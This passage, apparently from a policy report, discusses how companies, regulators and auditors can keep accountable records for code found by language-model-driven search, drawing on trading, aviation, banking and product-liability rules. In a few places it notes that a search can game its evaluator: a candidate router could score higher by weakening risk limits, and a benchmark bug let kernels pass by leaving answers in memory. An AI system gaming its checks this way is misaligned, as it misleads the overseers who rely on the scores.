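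From December 2027, manufacturers must also keep a technical file that describes how they designed and developed the product and includes test reports and an assessment of cybersecurity risks. The bill of materials must cover at least the top-level dependencies. Manufacturers do not have to give it to customers, but authorities can demand it if they need it to check compliance.

The act does not make clear whether the technical file for a discovered algorithm must mention the search. It requires "necessary information on the design and development" of the product, and an honest description of the routing rule's development could hardly leave the search out. But the file exists to show that the product is secure, so a manufacturer could argue that an evaluator for driving time is irrelevant. Manufacturers must keep the file for ten years after the product goes on the market or for the support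 period, whichever is longer. Under the EU's product liability rules, someone whose injury was slow to appear has up to 25 years to claim, and the file may be gone by then.

The act also leaves out many companies that run discovered code, because it covers only products supplied to others in the course of business. A warehouse company that uses its own routing rule counts as a manufacturer under the product liability rules, but this act would not require it to keep a technical file. The same is probably true of Google's scheduling rule.

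### American rules became optional

The United States had a narrower rule, which applied only to companies selling software to the federal government. A 2022 policy required agencies to collect a form in which the supplier declared that it followed certain secure development practices. The government also calls this form an attestation, but it describes a company's general practices, while a SLSA attestation describes one particular file. A supplier could truthfully sign the form without knowing that part of its product came from an automated search.

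On 23 January, the White House budget office cancelled the requirement in a memo, *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security* (Vought, 2026). Vought called the requirement "unproven and burdensome" and argued that it put compliance ahead of real investment in security. Agencies must still keep an inventory of their software and write their own policies. Using the form is now optional, as is requiring suppliers by contract to provide a bill of materials on request. The administration had already dropped a plan to write the form into federal procurement rules, according to Crowell & Moring's *Software De-Simplified* (2026). CISA's list from July creates no new requirements.

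Unlike some others in the industry, SAFECode did not find the form especially burdensome, according to its director, Lipner, in *Changing the Landscape for Software Security Attestation*. The industry association's main concern was that the form covered only some of the practices in the government's own guidance. Lipner argues that companies with mature security programmes would meet the full guidance anyway and would produce evidence of it as they worked.

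### Extending the record back to the search

A company could treat the discovery run as a separate build with its own attestation. SLSA describes a similar solution for companies that prepare their build settings on an untrusted computer. The inputs would be the seed program, the evaluator, the instructions and the version of the language model, and the output would be the selected code. The attestation for the ordinary build would continue from there. This is an inference from SLSA's format, not an established practice, and it would run into two difficulties.

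The company has to record an algorithm's provenance during the search that produces it. With ordinary software, a build service can sometimes create provenance afterwards by repeating the build and getting the same file. Repeating a search would usually give different code, because a language model's output varies from run to run.

No single party can vouch for the whole run. On Google Cloud, Google knows which model wrote each edit, but the customer runs the evaluator and sends back only scores. If Google signed the entire record, its signature would prove that the customer reported a score of 0.8 for a candidate, but not that the candidate deserved it. SLSA partly addresses this problem, since under it a build service should document which fields its customers control and it does not verify. The scores would belong on that list, and the customer would have to sign for them separately.

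Other proposals cover coding agents in general. The simplest is a line of text in the commit, such as the Linux kernel's "Assisted-by". Later engineers who see this line on a discovered algorithm can at least learn that a model wrote the code, but the line would be the same if a coding assistant had followed an engineer's design.

Farrag and Saber describe two more ambitious proposals from 2026. Nian and colleagues suggest ways to measure how well an agent system can be audited, including whether someone could reconstruct from its log who delegated a task to whom. Rhodes and Kang propose a "proof of execution" that combines a contract limiting what the agent may do, a tamper-evident log of events, and the information needed to replay those events. A program can then check whether the agent stayed within the contract.

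Rhodes and Kang acknowledge that such a proof does not show whether the contract was well chosen. The same would be true of a discovery run, where the evaluator replaces the contract. A flawless proof could show that the search followed its instructions and selected the highest-scoring routing rule, even if the evaluator's author never considered crowded aisles. SLSA now also has a way to express verified properties that fit none of its tracks. A company could use it to attest that someone had run the winning rule on new cases. That would be better evidence of quality, but it would still depend on who chose the cases.

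There is little evidence that companies use any of these methods for discovered code. Farrag and Saber say the proposals by Nian, Rhodes and their colleagues describe what systems ought to record, not what vendors' products do. CISA reports growing use of bills of materials since 2021 but gives no overall figure. Without a law requiring records of the search, pressure to keep them is most likely to come from customers. SLSA suggests that buyers can make its requirements part of a contract, and a company buying warehouse software could likewise ask for a signed record of any discovery run behind it. When a company runs a search for its own use, there is no such buyer, so its managers or insurer would have to ask for the record.

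## Audit rules: named owners, qualified tools and independent checks

Regulators in some industries already ask for such records. Stockbrokers, aircraft makers and banks depend on software that the people in charge did not write and may not fully understand. Their regulators wrote most of the rules before discovery runs became practical, so applying them to discovered code takes some interpretation.

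### Knight Capital and the market access rule

American stockbrokers answer for whatever their software sends to an exchange. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, adopted its market access rule in 2010. The text, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011), requires a broker to have:

- automatic limits that reject an order if it would exceed the firm's credit or capital thresholds, or if it looks like an error or a duplicate;
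- direct and exclusive control over those limits;
- a documented review of the controls at least once a year;
- a yearly certificate from the chief executive that the controls comply with the rule.

None of this depends on who or what wrote the trading software.

Knight Capital, which accounted for about a tenth of trading in listed US shares, was the first firm the SEC punished under the rule. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), Knight's order router, which split each customer's order into smaller ones and sent them to the market, still contained a function called Power Peg that Knight had stopped using in 2003. In 2005 Knight moved the code that counted how many shares it had already traded, and nobody retested Power Peg, which could no longer detect when an order was complete.

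In July 2012 Knight added a new feature to the router and reused the switch that had once turned on Power Peg. A technician copied the new code to only seven of the eight servers. Nobody checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure that required a check. When the market opened on 1 August, the eighth server started Power Peg and kept sending orders. Knight's staff tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the other seven servers, which started Power Peg there too. In 45 minutes, 212 customer orders turned into 4 million trades, or about 1,500 a second. Knight lost more than $460 million and nearly went bankrupt, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013).

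The SEC (2013) announced that Knight had agreed to pay $12 million without admitting or denying the findings. The firm was the only respondent. The SEC's order names neither the technician nor the author of Power Peg, and focuses on the controls that Knight lacked. Knight had no check comparing the orders leaving the router with those entering it, and no firm-wide capital limit could stop the router. Staff received 97 automatic emails about Power Peg before the market opened, but did not act on them. The chief executive's certificate was also defective because it stated only that Knight had "processes" to comply. The SEC accepted that this was a drafting error.

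The outcome would probably have been the same if a search had produced Power Peg. The missing controls would have limited the damage even if nobody understood the code, much as Google's Borg system prevents the discovered rule from sending a job to a machine without room for it. To catch this type of fault, the European Securities and Markets Authority now expects firms to add up the small orders and stop when their total exceeds the original order, according to its *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026).

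A firm that used a search to improve its order router would have to keep these limits outside the code that the search may rewrite. Otherwise a candidate router could raise its score by weakening them. The firm could not let the tool provider set the limits either. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the industry body that supervises American brokers, lists a similar failing in *Market Access Rule*, where a firm let a trading platform set the thresholds for the firm's orders.

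Such limits suit trading because every order passes through one gateway and has a size that software can measure. A warehouse could similarly use a program that blocks a sixth vehicle from entering an aisle. But someone would first have to anticipate crowding, which the evaluator's author did not do.

### The people a trading firm has to name

Holding the firm accountable doesn't settle who inside it should have known better. In April 2016 the SEC approved a FINRA rule that identifies some of these people in advance (SEC, 2016). Anyone "primarily responsible" for designing, developing or significantly modifying a trading algorithm must register as a securities trader and pass an exam, as must anyone who supervises that work day to day. FINRA wants at least one person to know both the trading strategy and its implementation well enough to judge whether the result is designed to comply with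 the rules. If a head trader decides on the strategy and a lead developer runs the team that builds it, both must register, but junior developers need not.

*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), which the UK kept after leaving the EU, requires someone designated by senior management to authorise each new trading algorithm and each substantial update. The firm must be able to cancel all its open orders at once, and must test each year whether its systems can handle twice the highest volume of the previous six months. Its risk managers must also validate the algorithms every year and write a report, which internal auditors examine and senior management approves.

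The firm must also record four facts about every material change to its trading software. The table shows how a firm might fill in that record for a discovered algorithm.

| Required fact | Change by a programmer | Change found by a search |
|---|---|---|
| When it happened | Date of the change | Date of the change; the search may have begun days earlier |
| Who made it | The programmer | Probably the engineer who committed the winning code, though the search produced it |
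| Who approved it | The approver | The approver |
| What it was | The programmer's description | What the new code does; the reason for it may only be a score |

The second row would mislead readers unless the firm added a note about the search. The third row, which an investigator would need most, causes no difficulty.

The UK's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises banks and large investment firms, expects every trading algorithm to have owners who are accountable for its "use and performance" (PRA 2018). The owners must make sure that the algorithm has been properly developed and tested, but they do not have to be its designers. A competent team that took no part in writing the code should test it, and a senior manager should be responsible for algorithmic trading as a whole. The firm should also keep an inventory of each algorithm's owner, approval date, permitted uses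 and restrictions, and show it to the regulator on request. An owner is therefore much like a guarantor, except that a regulator can check whether an algorithm has an owner.

The PRA also does not want firms to split a significant change into small ones that each get a lighter test. This would matter for discovered code, which often results from many small edits, because a firm would have to test the winning program as one large change.

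Naming owners does not ensure good records. In 2018, firms needed to improve how they documented development and testing, according to the *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* by the FCA, Britain's conduct regulator. A&O Shearman's *UK FCA multi-firm review findings of algorithmic trading controls under MiFID* (2025) reports that documentation was still a weakness in 2025, although firms' yearly self-assessments had improved. The FCA asked two firms to formally attest that they would make progress, according to its *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025).

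### Who registers when a search did the designing

A firm that uses a discovered strategy would probably still have to register someone as the strategy's designer, even though FINRA's registration rule seems to assume that a person designed the algorithm. When a firm hires another company to build a custom algorithm, the employee who directs that company must register. The evaluator's author is in a very similar position, because they decide what the search aims for.

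The same reasoning applies to a search that starts from a bought algorithm. National Law Review's *SEC Approves FINRA Rule Amendment Requiring Registration* gives the example of an employee who must register because they design and code a significant modification to an off-the-shelf product. FINRA generally counts any code change that affects the strategy's logic as significant, so an employee who uses a search to rewrite that logic would presumably have to register too. Even if a firm buys an algorithm and changes nothing, the person who monitors its performance must be a registered trader. Every algorithm a firm uses must therefore have at least one registered person assigned to it.

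A trading system that updated itself, as Jiang and colleagues' scheduler does, would conflict with the European requirement that a designated person authorise every substantial update. The firm might argue that each update was too small to count as substantial, but ESMA warns that small recalibrations can add up to a material change that nobody has tested. Its briefing is a non-binding tool for national supervisors (ESMA, 2026).

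Registration also doesn't show that an engineer knows when a discovered strategy would stop working. The exam tests the same knowledge of securities rules that ordinary traders need, such as which trades are illegal. FINRA expects its definition of an algorithmic strategy to change as new systems appear, which ThinkAdvisor's *FINRA Peeks Behind the Trading Algorithms Curtain* (2016) presents as an admission that rules cannot keep up with technology.

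ESMA expects firms to understand more. A firm that uses someone else's algorithm remains "fully and solely responsible" for compliance and must understand how the algorithm works. Its compliance staff need at least a general understanding, and the firm must be able to explain how AI affects the algorithm's decisions. A firm could probably meet this standard for a short formula like the Borg rule, unless ESMA also wanted to know why it has that form.

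These trading rules are still unusually specific. In *LAAF*, Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) reviewed 122 studies of accountability for language models and found that writers often call for human oversight without stating who should review, on what evidence and with what power to overrule. A British bank has to settle most of these questions before an algorithm makes its first trade. Its regulator also doesn't need to establish what a programmer was thinking, as the Singapore court did in *Quoine*.

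### Aviation: qualify the tool or verify what it produces

Aviation is stricter about code generated by tools. Aircraft makers usually show that their software is safe enough by following DO-178C, a standard the American body RTCA published in 2011 and regulators around the world accept. It assigns software a level based on the worst effect a failure could have. A companion standard, DO-330, covers the tools engineers use to make and test the software, and has its own tool qualification levels (TQL).

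| Software level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives to meet | Level for a tool that writes the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic, such as a crash | 71 | TQL-1 |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | TQL-2 |
| C | Major | 62 | TQL-3 |
| D | Minor | 26 | TQL-4 |

As a basic rule, a company must qualify any tool it uses to replace or automate a required step without verifying the output. To reach TQL-1, the tool's developer must write detailed requirements for the tool, trace its code to them and test it about as thoroughly as Level A flight software. This is expensive, but the engineering software company Ansys sells a qualified generator, SCADE KCG, that only translates diagrams into C code. Engineers still design the logic in the diagrams.

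A language model could hardly pass tool qualification. It consists of billions of numbers set by training, which nobody can trace to requirements for what the tool should do. Testing every line of the program that runs the model would show little about the code the model writes. Qualification also applies to a specific version of a tool for a specific use, but AlphaEvolve's default model keeps changing. The 1992 version of the aviation standard explicitly allowed only deterministic tools to qualify.

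That leaves verifying the output, which may be less work than it sounds, because only the winning program would fly. Engineers would treat it as if an untrusted programmer had written it.

The evaluator, however, is written by people and can be a fairly small program. To count its results as certification evidence, an aircraft maker would have to qualify it as a verification tool. DO-330 is more lenient with such tools because they can miss an error but cannot put one into the aircraft. The lowest level, TQL-5, is often enough, though a company that also uses the results to skip other work may need TQL-4. At either level, the company has to define what the tool must detect and show that it does. This would have been a good way to find the KernelBench bug that left the correct answers in memory. An engineer could have given the script a kernel that computed only half of its output and seen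 that it passed.

### Tracing code to requirements that nobody wrote

DO-178C also requires engineers to trace each system requirement through more detailed requirements to the code, and each piece of code back to a requirement. Designers normally write the detailed requirements before the code, but with discovered code, an engineer would have to work them out from the winning program.

The standard allows engineers to reconstruct missing documents for older software in this way, but the method can become circular. For example, the discovered cache rule deducts 40 points from an object that is not on the list of recent evictions. An engineer could write a requirement that the software do exactly that. The code would then meet the requirement because the engineer copied the requirement from the code.

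Aviation has a partial answer to this. A detail that doesn't follow from any higher requirement is called a "derived requirement", and engineers must explain why it exists and pass it to the team that assesses the safety of the whole system. That team needs to know whether the aircraft stays safe whatever the cache discards, not why 40 worked better than 30. If the aircraft does stay safe, "it performed best in tests" might be enough explanation for the number. If safety depends on the number, a certifier would probably want a better reason, and the company might have to give up the rule.

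Tests then have to cover the code as well as the requirements. From Level C upwards, tests must run every statement. At Level A, they must also show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome on its own. For a decision with four conditions, this takes at least five tests, while testing every combination takes 16. Gallego's kernel with a wrong constant would have failed even the Level C rule, because no test ran the branch containing the constant. The engineers would have had to add a test, which should have revealed the error, or delete the branch. Coverage would not have helped with the kernel that slowed down on unevenly spread numbers, since its tests could run every line without using such numbers.

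At Level A, 30 of the 71 objectives require independence, meaning that someone other than the author carries out the check. If a search wrote the code, every employee is formally independent of the author, including the engineer who wrote the evaluator. But that engineer would tend to overlook the same conditions when checking the code as when writing the evaluator, so it makes more sense to treat the engineer as the author.

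No aircraft maker seems to have announced that it flies code from a discovery run like AlphaEvolve's. The closest precedent is ACAS X, a system that warns pilots of a possible collision. Its predecessor followed rules that experts wrote by hand. For ACAS X, engineers described how aircraft move and assigned penalties to collisions and unnecessary alarms, and an optimisation program calculated a large table of the best advice for each situation. People chose the penalties, which play a role similar to an evaluator's, but nobody chose the entries in the table. Engineers relied heavily on simulated encounters to judge the result and changed the penalties when they disliked it.

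### Independent validation in banks

Banks also use formulas that few of their managers could explain. American regulators published their main guidance on such formulas, the *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, in 2011. They defined a model as a method that uses statistical, financial or mathematical theory to turn data into estimates, such as the chance that a borrower will default. They wanted each model validated by people who had neither built it nor had a stake in its approval. They called this aim "effective challenge" and recognised that it depends on the validators' independence, competence, incentives and influence in the bank.

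Under the 2011 guidance, validators assess whether the model is conceptually sound, monitor whether it still works as conditions change, and compare its estimates with what happened. In 2026 the Federal Reserve and two other agencies replaced the guidance with a revised version that gives banks more freedom to match their effort to the risk. The revision keeps these basic ideas but excludes generative and agentic AI from its scope. Because it is guidance, a bank does not break a rule merely by departing from it.

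If a bank used a search to find a formula for loan losses, the language model that wrote the edits would presumably fall outside the revised guidance. The formula would still count as a model because it estimates a loss using ordinary mathematics. The bank would therefore have to validate the formula but could largely ignore the tool that found it. This is close to aviation's solution, although the bank regulators reached it differently.

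Conceptual soundness would be the difficult part to check. Validators normally ask why the developers chose this theory and these variables, and a discovered formula may have no reason beyond its score. They could still check whether it behaves sensibly, for example by confirming that the estimated loss never falls when a borrower's debt rises. Comparing the formula's estimates with actual results is easier because it needs no explanation. But this is slow for a ten-year loan, and the formula may have caused losses by then. The 2011 guidance similarly had validators rely more on testing and on comparing results when banks bought models from vendors who kept the details secret.

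The guidance would also not cover some discovered code. JetBrains' B-tree only stores and finds data, so a bank that used such a structure would have no model to validate. The guidance might cover only part of a case like Klarna's. If an American bank used a search to rewrite the software that trains its credit model, validators would examine the trained model but might never look at the training code, where a fault could affect every later version.

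### Machine-checked proof

All of these checks rely on samples to some extent, but a proof can cover every input. In formal verification, someone writes an exact statement of what the code must do, and a small, trusted program checks each step of a proof that the code does it. A reviewer has to understand only the statement, not the code or the proof.

Formal verification has long taken too much work for most software. Verifying the seL4 operating system kernel, the best-known example, took 20 person-years. AI has sharply reduced the work required. *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a project with Anthropic's partner Theorem in which Claude wrote machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries, in some cases after fixing bugs it had found.

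Anyone who relies on one of these proofs has to read what it states, because the proofs establish less than a phrase like "verified library" suggests. The proof for one RISC-V library shows that single-threaded test programs built from the library cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. It does not cover larger inputs or multithreaded programs, and a program without memory errors could still compute the wrong answer.

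Cryptography has already combined proof with search. *CryptOpt* (2023), by Kuepper, Erbsen and colleagues, describes a system that looks for faster versions of the arithmetic behind secure internet connections. It works roughly like this:

1. Fiat Cryptography, an earlier project whose verified code Google uses in Chrome, supplies a program that is already proved correct.
2. The search makes a random change to the order or choice of machine instructions.
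3. It times the old and new versions on a real processor and keeps the change if the code is no slower.
4. After many rounds, a checker confirms that the final machine code computes the same result as the original program for every input. Kuepper and colleagues proved the checker itself correct.

CryptOpt's search found the fastest known code for two widely used calculations on recent Intel processors, including one that secures Bitcoin. Nobody has to explain why the winning order of instructions is faster, because that order cannot change the answer. People supplied the underlying mathematics, so the search discovered only the arrangement of the instructions. The checker is similar to the tool that Gorantala and colleagues wanted for their encryption routine, but CryptOpt's task is easier because its programs are straight sequences of arithmetic without loops.

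The statement is also unusually easy to write in this field. For one common method, the code has to multiply two numbers and give the remainder after division by 2²⁵⁵ − 19, and mathematicians agree on what that means. But a routine proven to always give the right answer may still reveal a secret key if it takes slightly longer for some keys than for others, so someone has to decide whether the statement should cover timing.

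Proving that an algorithm meets its specification moves accountability to whoever wrote the specification. Suppose a warehouse company proved that a routing rule found by automated search never sends more than five vehicles into one aisle. If the rule did send in a sixth, the proof checker or the proof's description of the computer must have been wrong, which is very unlikely. If five vehicles were enough to crush a worker in a narrow aisle, the person who chose the limit would have to explain that choice, and nobody could blame the search or the reviewer who did not understand the code.

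The person writing the specification also has to anticipate unwanted solutions that the search might find. A rule that never sends out a vehicle would satisfy the limit of five. A second requirement, that every order leave the warehouse within a day, would exclude that solution. Specifications can have the same gaps as evaluators, but a short list of requirements is easier for a safety officer or a worker to read than a test script.

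Even where people disagree about the requirements, a proof can show exactly what the code does. In *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for the Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2015) proved under which conditions advice from ACAS X keeps two aircraft apart, then compared those conditions with the advice table in the version of the time. In some situations, the table's advice did not meet the conditions. This gave the system's developers specific cases to examine, which neither the optimisation program nor an average score could have provided.

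### Who checks, who pays and what they may see

A named owner, an aviation engineer and a bank's validator usually all work for the company whose code they check. Independence within a company is useful, but the same chief executive may set everyone's pay. An outside auditor is more independent, but often not fully, because the company normally chooses and pays the auditor.

The Knight case shows how a regulator can reduce this problem. Knight's settlement with the SEC required it to hire a consultant, at its own expense, to examine how it developed, tested and released software, and the SEC's staff could object to its choice. Knight had to give the consultant access to its files and employees. The consultant had to send the report to the SEC and Knight at the same time, so Knight could not ask for changes before the regulator saw it. If Knight thought a recommendation was impractical, it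 could propose an alternative, which the consultant had to evaluate. These are good terms, but Knight accepted them only after losing $460 million.

Without such terms, outsiders usually see much less. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) notes that external audits of AI systems typically have limited insight into a company's internal processes and logs. For a discovered algorithm, an auditor with only the released code could run new tests and read it line by line, but could not find out whether the company had ignored a safer candidate or whether anyone had warned about a condition that the evaluator left out. An auditor also needs permission to talk to staff, because the floor workers who knew about crowding may not appear in any file.

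In late 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to hire outside auditors and form internal safety teams by 31 December, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later. The commitments are voluntary, and the auditors have barely started work.

Some AI companies already give outside evaluators unusual access. *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes how six employees of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, received access similar to that of Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) describes OpenAI's agreements with METR and three other organisations. They publish independently, though OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.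 Anthropic compares its METR evaluators to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks, but a company can end a voluntary arrangement, which a bank cannot do with its examiners.

These audits would probably do little for someone hurt by a discovered algorithm. They cover the companies that build the most capable models, and mainly the risks of those models. An auditor at Google might examine how the company tests Gemini, and could perhaps look at its own use of AlphaEvolve for the Borg scheduler if the agreed scope allowed it. But customers keep their own evaluators, so an auditor at Google would not discover that the warehouse company forgot to simulate a particular week, and no auditor is required to inspect the warehouse.

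## Which records of the discovery make accountability workable

Outsiders are unlikely to inspect a discovered algorithm before it hurts someone. An investigator who arrives afterwards depends on the records that the companies involved made and kept. The data that a discovery run produces automatically doesn't include why a reviewer accepted the chosen algorithm or which conditions the team knew it had not tested, so those records exist only if someone writes them at the time.

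### Ten records and who would ask for them

In the table, "minimum" marks the records a company should keep for any discovered algorithm it deploys, and "full" marks those it should add when a failure could injure someone or cause a large loss.

| Record | Question it answers | Who would ask | Set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem statement and known exclusions | What was the code for, and which conditions did the team knowingly leave out? | Buyer, regulator, claimant's lawyer | Minimum |
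| Seed program | What did the new code replace, and was the old code safer? | Claimant's expert | Minimum |
| Evaluator version and test data | Which conditions affected the score? | Investigator, court | Minimum |
| Model version and prompts | Did the fault come from something the tool provider controlled? | Deployer, tool provider | Version: minimum; prompts: full |
| Archive and lineage | Which edit introduced the fault, and did the search find anything safer? | Claimant's expert | Lineage: minimum; rest of archive: full |
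| Held-out results | Did the gain survive on cases the search had not used? | Approver, insurer | Minimum |
| Reviewer's written reasons | What did the reviewer check, and what could they not explain? | Employer, court | Minimum |
| Release approval | Who accepted the code, and what did they know? | Regulator, court | Minimum |
| Named owner | Who has to explain the code today? | Anyone affected | Minimum |
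| Monitoring and rollback log | Which version was running, where, and how quickly could staff withdraw it? | Accident investigator | Versions, incidents and rollbacks: minimum; detailed measurements: full |

Existing formats cover only part of this list. Pelleriti and colleagues had to design a common format for their 121 runs because the four search systems logged different things. The format holds the run's settings, the source code of every candidate, the evaluator's output, the parent links, the prompts and the environment needed to rerun the evaluator. They excluded any run they could not re-evaluate. The format has no place for an approval or an owner because they were studying searches, not companies.

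Ojewale and colleagues put more weight on human decisions. Their design records approvals and waivers in the same log as technical events. A waiver lets a team depart from a normal control for a limited time or purpose. Each approval or waiver entry records who made the decision, their reasons, what it covers and any conditions. A company that released a routing rule before finishing its tests could record a waiver that expires after two weeks, and an investigator could later check whether anyone had finished the tests.

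No single company will normally hold all ten records. On Google Cloud, Google holds the archive and the customer holds the evaluator, though customers can download each candidate's code and scores. An experiment's settings also include the model used, but according to Google Cloud, experiments created before 30 June 2026 have no model entry if the customer did not choose one. An investigator could usually infer the model from the creation date, because Google publishes which model was the default at which time.

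*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) suggests how to divide record-keeping duties for AI agents. Developers would build the logging, deployers would configure and protect it, and whoever runs the software that coordinates several agents would keep the records consistent across organisations. Nobody has that coordinating role once a discovered algorithm is on sale, so the sales contract should assign it. The company that sells the finished product seems the best choice, because injured people will usually approach it first.

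### Where the minimum ends

In *Auditable Agents*, Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) offer a useful way to decide what belongs in the minimum set. They consider rules that a program can check against a log, such as "this action needs prior approval". The check has three possible results: the agent complied, it broke the rule, or the log does not contain enough information to decide. They prove, in what they acknowledge is not a deep result, that if the log has no field for a fact the rule depends on, the check always returns the third result, however many events the log contains. A company that kept 6,000 scores but not the test conditions would therefore be unable to show whether anyone had tested on a wet floor.

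A record therefore belongs in the minimum set if a question about one of the five human decisions cannot be answered without it. The record also needs enough detail to answer the question. An entry stating that someone ran a held-out test is of little use without the test cases and scores.

Records also differ in whether anyone could recreate them later. An expert can measure how the released code performs on new cases as long as the code still exists. But no one can honestly reconstruct a reviewer's reasons or a list of known exclusions after an accident, because by then everyone knows what went wrong. These two records are the least technical in the table and probably the most important to write before release.

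Records of the rejected candidates are needed less often. The deployed program's lineage is enough to find the edit that introduced a fault, and it is short, with a median of six programs even for the mathematical problems that Pelleriti and colleagues studied. The rest of the archive mainly helps to establish whether a safer design was available, which matters a great deal after an injury but much less if JetBrains' index is slower than expected.

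### How a log can reveal tampering

A company under investigation has an obvious motive to improve its records. The usual protection is a hash chain, in which each entry's fingerprint depends on the one before it:

hᵢ = SHA-256(entryᵢ followed by hᵢ₋₁)

Suppose someone changes the fortieth entry, a reviewer's note, after an accident. Its recalculated hash, h₄₀, no longer matches the one stored in the log. If they replace the stored hash too, the new one doesn't match the value stored with entry 41. A short program can recalculate the whole chain and report the first mismatch, as the software by Ojewale and colleagues does.

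With the chain alone, the log's owner can still change entry 40 undetected by recalculating every later hash. Ojewale and colleagues write that recalculating the chain also confirms that nobody has cut the log short, but this is true only if the checker knows where the log should end. Deleting the last ten entries leaves a shorter chain that is still valid. Giving the latest hash to an outsider addresses both problems. The company could send it to a customer with each release, or to a public time-stamping service. The hash is only 64 characters long and reveals nothing about the log's contents.

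Nian and colleagues rank logs by how well they protect the evidence: no protection, entries that nobody can delete or reorder, hash-chained entries, and digitally signed entries. A signature lets outsiders check who signed an entry. But a company could rewrite its log and sign it with its own key, so the copy held outside the company is still needed.

None of these methods can detect an entry that was false from the start or an event that nobody logged. Automatic logging reduces that risk for technical events. For human decisions, requiring the entry before the next step begins helps.

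The order of entries can also show whether the team chose the winner before running the held-out test, which is necessary for an unbiased score. *Actions with Receipts* (2026) describes a way to check AI agents' work that finalizes the record of an agent's actions before anyone adds the evaluator's answers. A company could do much the same by logging the winning program's hash before the held-out result.

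### Why nobody can simply run the search again

Rerunning a saved program through a saved evaluator usually reproduces its score. Google Cloud advises customers with simulators to replay fixed scenarios with fixed random seeds, so that the same program gets the same score each time. An investigator needs the evaluator, its data and the software it depended on. For a speed test, the investigator also needs the same kind of chip.

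Repeating the search is much harder. For each of 36 moments when a search had found a new best program, Pelleriti and colleagues gave a model the original prompt ten more times. The resulting programs almost always ran, but the median rate of exact matches with the original program was zero. The new programs typically reached 76% of the original score using different methods. An investigator who repeats a search may therefore find code of roughly similar quality without recovering the code that failed.

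Language models normally choose each word partly at random. Setting a parameter called temperature to zero removes most of this randomness, and AlphaEvolve lets customers set it. But *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), which tested models on an economics exam, reports that OpenAI's reasoning models do not support the setting and that it has no effect on DeepSeek's reasoning model. Even at a temperature of zero, a model may give different answers to the same prompt. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that a provider's servers process many customers' requests in batches, and that the batch size can change the order of the arithmetic and therefore the rounding. Rounding matters most when the next word is uncertain. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026), a study of several chips and models, found large variations for words with a probability between 0.2 and 0.8 and almost none for words with a probability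 near 0 or 1.

*Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) calls exactly repeatable output a "tractable engineering problem", although current solutions slow the servers down. A company that runs a downloadable model on its own machines could adopt one of these solutions, but a customer of a hosted service has to wait for the provider to do so.

The provider may also withdraw the model. Customers cannot use a model after its retirement date, according to Google Cloud's *Model versions and lifecycle*. Google Cloud announced in spring 2026 that it would retire Gemini 2.5 Flash on 16 October. That model was the default for AlphaEvolve experiments before 30 June but is no longer on AlphaEvolve's list of supported models. Providers may also change a model without changing its name, according to *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026), so even a recorded name may not identify exactly what ran.

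In *Proof of Execution*, Rhodes and Kang (2026) avoid the problem by saving what an agent received from outside and reusing it during replay. For a discovery run, this would mean storing every reply from the model. An investigator could then follow the search from prompt to edit to score and confirm that it chose its winner by its own rules, without calling the model at all. But this kind of replay can only repeat what happened, so the investigator could not use it to learn what the search would have found if the evaluator had included wet floors.

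### How long to keep the records, and at what cost

How long a company should keep the records depends on the harm that the code could cause. Under the EU's product liability rules, an injured person generally has three years to sue after learning of the damage, the defect and who is liable. There is also an overall limit of ten years, or 25 for injuries that are slow to appear. This limit runs separately for each item sold, so a company that sells vehicles with the same discovered rule from 2027 to 2032 should keep the records until at least 2042, and longer if someone has already sued.

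Keeping records for ten years is usually enough for a vehicle, because a collision causes immediate injury. A medical instrument could justify 25 years, because a patient may not discover the harm from a wrong result for a long time. If code can only cause financial loss, the main time limit is usually the one for contract claims, which is generally six years in England. GitHub keeps its audit log for only 180 days, so a company should copy the approvals it needs into its own records.

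Storage is cheap. The runs that Pelleriti and colleagues studied used about 33,000 tokens (pieces of words) of prompts and replies per program, and a token is roughly four bytes of text. Google recommends at most about 5,000 lines of code per candidate, or some 200,000 bytes at 40 bytes a line. For a search the size of Klarna's, this gives

6,000 × (33,000 × 4 + 200,000) bytes ≈ 2 gigabytes

At an assumed price of $0.02 per gigabyte per month, storing all of it for 25 years would cost about $12. Test data could be much larger, but a terabyte would cost only $6,000 over the same period.

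Measurements from live use fill storage faster. Fifty vehicles that each record 100 bytes ten times a second for 16 hours a day would produce about 10 terabytes in ten years. A company could keep full detail for the seconds around each emergency stop and only a summary of the rest.

Keeping the evaluator usable is the bigger expense. A simulator from 2026 may not run on the computers of 2045, so the company should also save the software it depends on and occasionally check that everything still runs. It should also list the tested conditions in plain text, which will be readable even if the simulator no longer runs.

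### Trade secrets and privacy

An evaluator can reveal what a company values and how it operates, and an archive may contain years of engineering work. Ojewale and colleagues propose that companies share signed references instead of the records themselves. A software firm could give its customer the hash of the evaluator, the version of the code and a signed statement of the conditions tested. The firm keeps the evaluator, and if a court later orders its release, the customer can use the hash to check that it is the same file.

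But a buyer can't tell from a hash whether the tests were any good. The buyer still needs the list of conditions and exclusions, which a firm can usually share without revealing its code. Rhodes and Kang mention more advanced cryptography that could prove a record valid without showing it, but leave this for future work.

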